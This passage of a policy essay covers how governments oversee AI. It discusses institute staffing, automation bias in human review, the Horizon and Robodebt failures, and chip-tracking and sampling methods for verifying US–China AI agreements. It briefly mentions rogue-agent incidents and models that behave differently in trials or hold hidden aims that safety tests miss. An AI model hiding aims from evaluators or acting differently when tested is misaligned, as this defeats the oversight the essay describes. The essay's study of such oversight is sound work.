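These bodies' budgets are badly matched to their powers. Judging by the American figure, Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI, but developers can refuse to deal with it. The AI Office can require them to cooperate, but its staff also promote AI research and adoption, and more than two dozen companies signed the EU's Code of Practice in its first weeks.

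Britain competes for specialists by paying them well above normal civil service rates. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of one of the institute's advertisements, shows that £68,770 of the £145,000 is ordinary salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times that total. Most departments cannot offer the allowance. The Independent reported an earlier warning from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, that government pay was too low to attract the digital staff it needed.

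Security rules further limit the pool of qualified staff. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but the highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence in Britain. An excellent researcher who arrives from abroad may therefore be allowed to test a model but not to read the intelligence about who wants to misuse it.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute in the autumn Budget, and £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. Some of the government's new capacity will depend on the companies it is trying to assess. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a national programme on AI and biological threats. Scientists who build their methods around the two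 companies' models may find it awkward to recommend restricting either one.

An institute that tests AI models has to explain its findings to people who will never run a test. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said it was "highly uncertain". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times) reports that he read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee. Burnham could act on the letter without understanding how models are tested, and he could judge from the stated uncertainty how firmly to believe it. But his response shows the limits of his powers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes him asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's evaluations.

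Parliament has found it harder to get the institute's time. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had left its July request for a meeting, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

### How well people check automated advice

Officials also have trouble, on a smaller scale, interpreting the AI they use in their own decisions. Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will review each one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect, so the promise can end up justifying the use of a faulty system.

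The experimental evidence is older than modern AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the other instruments showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65% of the time.

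Expertise helps less than one might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
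| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As an illustration, suppose the ministry's clerks performed like the most experienced radiologists and the agent got 95 of every 100 claims right. The clerks would correct about two of the agent's five mistakes but overturn about 17 of its correct decisions, raising the number of wrong decisions from five to about 20. The real figures could be much better, because benefit claims are unlike breast scans, which the radiologists had to place in one of several categories. The example still shows why a ministry should count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn as well as the mistakes they catch. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

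Civil servants don't necessarily defer to a computer more than to a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits had made Dutch officials alert to the danger. These results are consistent with the cockpit study, since people can rely too heavily on both algorithms and human experts.

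The ministry can test its reviewers as it would test an AI monitor, by planting some wrong refusals among the claims they review. It could also give them more time per case, because a clerk who has to approve 200 letters a day will approve them without checking them properly, whatever the policy on human review requires.

AI agents are harder to review because they take many steps and vendors may change them often. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) combines a literature review with interviews with civil servants in AI-related jobs. It found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, but that agents need continuous supervision by people close to the work. If a ministry's approval board meets every quarter and the vendor updates the agent every month, the board will examine only one version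 in three.

The study identifies where agents put pressure on public bodies but does not measure whether continuous supervision catches more errors. Donaldson, writing for a software firm in *Oversight is a capability that runs, not a gate you pass once*, endorses the proposal but notes that it leaves open who would staff the supervision and what they could stop. He also doubts that anyone has shown such supervision is affordable for highly autonomous systems.

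### Horizon

The British Post Office and the Australian welfare system both caused great harm with ordinary software that experts could fully understand. These cases are a test of whether poor understanding is what stops officials from acting on evidence.

British post offices used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999. If it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself.

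Evidence of errors existed throughout. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known faults, and they could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that put wrong balances in some accounts, and they noted that news of it might affect court cases about Horizon's data. In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants the Post Office had hired, reported that two bugs had affected 76 branches. That same month a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not pass this advice to the people it had prosecuted until 2020, a year after a High Court judge found the original version of Horizon far from robust.

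The people who could read the error log had no duty to the subpostmasters, who needed it but did not know it existed. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, which a subpostmaster could hardly do without Fujitsu's records. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so the callers did not connect their cases. When ministers asked questions, the Post Office assured them that the system was sound.

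### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, fully under way by 2016, for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless she could produce old payslips, the department could demand money she did not owe.

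Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other claimants could not cite the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had also misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The government conceded in court in 2019 that this use of averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people.

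Capability asymmetry cannot explain either failure. A lawyer's memo and a list of software faults are both readable, and spotting the error in the averaging takes only school-level maths. The information reached people who would have suffered if it were true, and who had the power to treat it as somebody else's mistake. Better technical training for those officials would probably have changed little, but it might have made a large difference if the error log had gone directly to a regulator or judge with no stake in Horizon's success. The two cases do not show that Rost's worry is mistaken, because an organisation that ignores a plain memo will find it even easier to ignore a contested finding about a model's internal states.

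### Borrowing and sharing expertise

Secondments can bring specialists into a department quickly. An engineer on loan from a developer would know which part of a system card to doubt, but she might hesitate to embarrass an employer she plans to return to. The department could avoid this by borrowing someone from a university or the national institute, or by barring secondees from work on their employer's products.

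Sharing one institute between many departments or several countries spreads the cost of scarce staff, and Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other governments. But an institute that takes two months to arrange a meeting with Parliament will not have much time for a single benefits contract. Rost points out that its remit also excludes bias and discrimination, which are among the harms the ministry would most need to look for. The ministry would get more help from a small team serving all the departments that make decisions about individuals.

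Departments are also training existing staff. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a frontier AI programme for civil servants that has reached over 400 people. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is written for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. Such training can help generalists recognise when a question needs an expert, though it cannot make them experts.

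AI tools could read far more than any of these people. A model might compare every refusal letter with the benefit rules overnight and pick out 30 for a caseworker to review. This works best when she can easily check the model's answer, for instance because it quotes the rule and the sentence the agent may have misread. If she has to trust its judgement without checking, she is in the same position as the students in the cockpit. Even the specialists who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not rely on their AI assistants' analysis.

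### Proof drills

Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes a simpler check in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a supervisor picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and asks for its complete record by a deadline. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some work, with the time allowed depending on the risk. Suppose the benefits official picks a claim that the agent recommended refusing on 3 March. The file would have to contain:

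- the claim as the agent received it, its recommendation, any changes a clerk made and the final decision, all with times;
- the version of the model that was running that day, with its instructions and settings, and who had approved them;
- the documents that shaped the outcome, such as a medical letter, and where each came from;
- the name of the person responsible for the review, the checks they made, and any changes to the system afterwards, with the reasons.

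The official can judge much of this without knowing how a model works. She can see whether the medical letter belongs to the right claimant and whether the clerk opened it before approving the refusal. If the ministry can't produce the file, Bouzoukas would treat that as a fault to repair and test again, and it does not prove wrongdoing. Even a complete file does not prove that the decision was right or show how often the agent makes mistakes.

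A single drill may miss a common problem. If the ministry could not reconstruct one case in five, one drill on a randomly chosen case would have a 20% chance of revealing this, and ten would have an 89% chance. The supervisor has to choose the cases, because a vendor would pick well-documented ones.

A drill on one Robodebt demand would have exposed the scheme's flaw at once, because the file would have contained an annual income figure but no evidence of fortnightly earnings. A drill on a Horizon shortfall would have required Fujitsu's detailed records for that branch, including any remote changes. The Post Office prosecuted many people without obtaining such records. But officials in both organisations already knew enough to be worried, so the drills would have helped only if an outsider who could demand an answer had run them.

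### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Some people think the difficulty is exaggerated, since officials approve drugs and aircraft that they could not design. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadied patients' moods, because trials showed that it did. The ministry could test the agent the same way, without anyone needing to understand the model. It would assign claims at random to the agent or to clerks, and experienced caseworkers would judge the results without knowing which was which. With about 2,200 claims in each group, the ministry would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7%.

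Rost acknowledges that officials can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works inside. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on correction because it can recall devices. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI.

The comparison works well for a narrow task with a measurable result, and less well for a frontier model. Unlike a pill, which stays the same compound and has a few approved uses, a general-purpose model has countless uses, may behave differently in a trial, and may be replaced by its developer within months. The FDA partly addresses the problem of change by letting a manufacturer set out in advance how it may alter a device, and requiring another review if it goes further. The ministry could put the same condition in its contract. However, the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI when Rost wrote, and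 he reports that the agency had lost about 15% of its workforce.

The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug until the company produces trial results in a form its reviewers know how to read. AI regulators mostly lack that power, and the tests they would demand are less settled. The comparison is therefore a better argument for giving AI regulators more authority and staff than for the view that they can already cope.

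An experienced regulator can lose track of a product, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the approval work. During development, Boeing gave the aircraft's automatic flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and key officials at the agency did not learn of the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and an international review found that the agency had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. The agency needed to hear about the change and have someone on its own staff who would see why it mattered, but its officials did not need to be able to write the software themselves.

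## Verification between rival states

The US aviation regulator can order Boeing to hand over its records, but nobody has that authority over the United States or China. If the two countries agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would have to take the other's word or find a way to check it, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

### The transparency-security trade-off

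Rival states have long had trouble verifying limits on each other's weapons. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals that both arm could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. A state can show a rival that it isn't cheating in secret by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy, such as how a base is defended.

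Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while a rival watches. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat when

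[*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater would gain from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for complying. The cheater loses *S* if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the finished weapon soon becomes known.

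Suppose *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 8. If a secret project has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival must detect at least 44% of unfinished projects to deter one. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the rival must detect 78%. If the inspected state cannot safely allow inspections that detect more than 60%, the two states can reach an agreement about the slower weapon but not the faster one. This is discouraging for AI, where a secret project might succeed quickly.

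### Battleships, palaces and missiles

States can verify some agreements without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard and spies or newspapers would notice it. They failed to limit aircraft, whose factories could switch from civilian to military production. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", its depleted stocks of war material.

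Iraq shows what can happen when there is a severe trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections of that office and his palaces would have revealed how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

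The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round of talks, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but Washington later realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

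The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered, though it is harder to say how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe it was largely from what officials believed, and a government that does not want an agreement can always claim that inspectors would be spies. But much of their evidence comes from private records, such as British Cabinet papers and tapes of Saddam's meetings, where officials had less reason to pretend.

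### When the secret is a file

Agreements on AI seem at first to be hard to verify. An inspector who can copy a model's weights can steal the model, whereas a missile inspector cannot take the missile. The same chips can train medical or military models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian value. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing.

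Those tools might also make the trade-off milder than it was for missiles. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that a human inspector remembers whatever he happens to see. But both sides can read an inspection program in advance and confirm that it will keep and transmit only the agreed result.

Harack also led a longer study of the subject at Oxford, *Verification for International AI Governance*, written with Trager and colleagues and published in 2025. It sorts possible agreements into five families and estimates whether states could verify an example of each.

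| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what one side knows about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
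| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already verify some agreements, mostly ones that involve sharing something, but they can't yet verify most agreements that would restrict what a rival may build.

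These estimates are the researchers' judgement, based on published work and conversations with specialists. They deliberately made the technical problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly get more from each chip, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. The "yes" for data centres therefore rests on fairly cautious assumptions about technology but less cautious ones about politics, since it depends on governments making a serious effort for years.

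Harack and colleagues describe four kinds of verification tool:

- a state's own satellites and spies, which need no cooperation;
- security features built into AI chips;
- separate devices placed elsewhere in a data centre, for example on its network cables;
- access to the people who do the work.

Harack and colleagues expect new features on chips to take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the chips, produce them and replace enough of the old ones. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not rule out a hidden function. Separate devices can be simpler, and Harack and colleagues think they might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. That looks like a best case, since they also say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale are still unknown.

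Proving that a banned model does not exist is as hard for states as it is for developers, whatever tools they use. A government would have to account for every place where such a model might exist. Inspectors can reduce this task by asking for a full declaration, looking for omissions, and tracking something that every large project needs. For AI, the best candidate is chips, which are easier to count than data or ideas.

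### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, released before formal peer review, reached similar conclusions. It divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

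| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features on AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Hackers may defeat them, and rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
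| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The two studies differ most on how much verification can rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and spying as three full layers of verification, because a large AI project involves many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for an early Gemini model. Harack and colleagues consider staff too unreliable to be the only check on an agreement, but useful as a second one. Their caution seems right for the longer term, because a project in which AI does most of the engineering would have fewer people who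 could reveal it.

The two studies also differ in scope. The RAND team covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, while the Oxford team wants methods that could extend to smaller sites. Miles Brundage is an author of both studies, so their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

If six layers of verification failed independently and each had a 30% chance of catching a breach, together they would have an 88% chance. But a government that wants to cheat will look for the kind of breach that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre.

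### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a large model on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. An American developer has to show Chinese inspectors that its new model complies, without letting them see the model. The check could work like this:

1. **Declare the chips.** The developer lists its large groups of chips and where they are. Inspectors visit a random sample and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's records.
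2. **Record the computation.** During training, the chips or sealed devices on the network turn the code, the data and each saved copy of the model into "commitments". A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file, but if anyone alters the file later, the string will no longer match. The inspectors receive the strings, and the developer keeps the files.
3. **Choose a sample.** Once they have the strings, the inspectors pick segments of the training run at random. The developer cannot tidy up those segments, because it has already committed to them.
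4. **Run the sample again.** The developer brings the files for those segments to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings. They then load the saved model from the start of each segment, repeat the training, and compare the result with the next saved model.
5. **Test the rule.** The same computers search the training data for banned sequences. Only a "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

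The inspectors may also need to keep their files secret, because a list of dangerous sequences could help someone make a weapon, and a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to pass it. The neutral data centre would therefore have to hide each side's files from the other.

Several parts of this procedure still need work. Two honest runs of the same training may differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so the comparison has to allow some error, and a cheat may try to hide within that margin. A developer might also fabricate a convincing record of training that never took place, and detecting this would require further tests. The neutral data centre is still an idea, and Harack and colleagues say researchers need to draw up a realistic plan for it.

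A developer could instead use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the declared code, applied to the committed data, gives the committed model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the code, the data or the model, and without repeating the training. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, which makes the method impractical for the largest models at present. The proof would also cover only the calculation the developer chose to prove, so the developer could still train another model elsewhere.

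A third option, confidential computing, is already on sale. Some recent chips can run an agreed program on data that the chip's owner cannot read. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used this kind of technology in a demonstration in which each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale now for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined American or Chinese attack. The record of known flaws supports his caution, as Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and a rival's versions of these security features.

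### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, but inspectors need to repeat only a random sample. By the statistical rule of three, if 1% of the declared work violates the agreement, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a breach. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the run, so if a run has a million segments of equal length, repeating 300 takes 0.03% of the original computing.

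| Share of segments that break the rule | Chance that a check recognises a breach | Number of checks | Chance of finding a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well against a breach that takes up a substantial part of the training run, but badly against a short one. For example, a developer might teach a finished model about viruses in a final stage that uses a tiny share of the computing. Baker and colleagues accept that their methods could miss breaches this small, so inspectors should also test the final model.

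The calculation also assumes that the breach is in the declared work. If the developer trained the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, no number of checks of the declared work would find it.

### Finding undeclared work

A developer could hide a training run inside a declared data centre by saying that some of its chips were idle or doing something else. Power meters could reveal that the chips used more electricity than the declared work needed, and inspectors could ask why a job took twice as long as it should have. But estimates of the power and time a job needs are rough. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to count as a large project by RAND's definition.

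A secret data centre would be harder to find. The most promising method is to track chips from the few factories that can make them until the chips are destroyed, and to check the location of a random sample. If the factories had made 10 million chips and inspectors could account for 9.9 million, a secret project could have at most 100,000, unless there was also a secret factory. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the agreement began, which might be difficult. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

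Satellites might spot the construction of a hidden data centre or, with infrared cameras, its heat. Companies that sell specialised data-centre equipment could report unusual orders. Avoiding one method of detection may expose the project to another. For example, a government that hid its data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater data centres, whose staff might reveal the project.

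Militaries may refuse to reveal where their chips are, because an enemy could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed containers that report how they are used while their location stays secret. Nobody has shown that this works, and an inspector who cannot visit a container has to rely entirely on its seals.

Inspectors would also raise false alarms, because companies lose chips and meters break. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state that may face punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary halt at the data centre or impose a partial penalty.

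### Where things stood in late 2026

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. The request matters because a slowdown that rival states could verify would ease their fear of losing a race. But signing the letter did not oblige any company to admit inspectors.

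Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Such talks fit the first family in the Oxford study, because each side can decide what to reveal and neither has to inspect the other. They could still help a later agreement by giving inspectors someone to contact about a strange meter reading.

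Verification technology is at the stage of small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), a post, describes projects at two companies. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computation. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its findings should be more credible than the companies' own. Both companies would benefit from more government funding. Monitoring one rack is far from monitoring a national network of data centres.

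The pilots aim to verify narrow claims, for instance that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. This is a sensible place to start because inspectors can check known chips in a known building without searching a whole country.

### The sceptics' case

The best argument for doubting that rival states could verify an AI agreement is the history of arms control. Most of the Cold War agreements that Coe and Vaynman examined covered weapons that each side could watch from a distance, and treaties with intrusive inspections, like the INF Treaty, were rare. States took decades to work out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to look inside civilian laboratories full of trade secrets. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme.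 AI is more like biology than like battleships because the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes.

Agreements with inspections can also collapse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine. By then, the INF Treaty and the treaties on observation flights and conventional forces in Europe had also collapsed.

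An analysis in War on the Rocks defends arms control, arguing that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The INF Treaty followed the failure of an earlier round of talks and lasted more than 30 years. An AI agreement that lasted five years might still cover a dangerous period.

Time is a more serious problem for AI, because both studies expect strong verification to take years of work, while the best models change every few months. As algorithms improve, developers also need fewer chips for a given level of ability, so a hidden project too small to matter this year may matter in three years. Baker and colleagues concede that no system could prevent such projects indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up.

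Even perfect verification could show only whether both states had followed the agreed rule, and that rule might be the wrong one. Inspectors could confirm that a model had passed an agreed safety test, but the test might miss a hidden aim. The inspectors also could not punish a breach. As in the inspection game between a regulator and a developer, detection deters breaches only if it leads to a penalty, and the United States and China cannot fine each other.

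Verification can be dangerous in itself. Some proposals would make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission. This would make cheating much harder, but it would also let whoever controlled the permissions switch off another country's hospitals and banks if they ran on those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Smaller countries may still object if two powers write the rules for everyone. India considered the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so it refused to join and later built its own.

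The sceptics are probably right that the United States and China could not verify a broad limit on AI today, but that is a weak reason to delay research on verification. The INF negotiators could offer a safer form of inspection only after someone had worked out how to do it. Governments can also make later inspections easier without waiting for an agreement. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to military bases, where they might have identified targets for an attack. A country that trains its largest models inside a weapons laboratory will have good reason to refuse inspections even if it is complying with the agreement.
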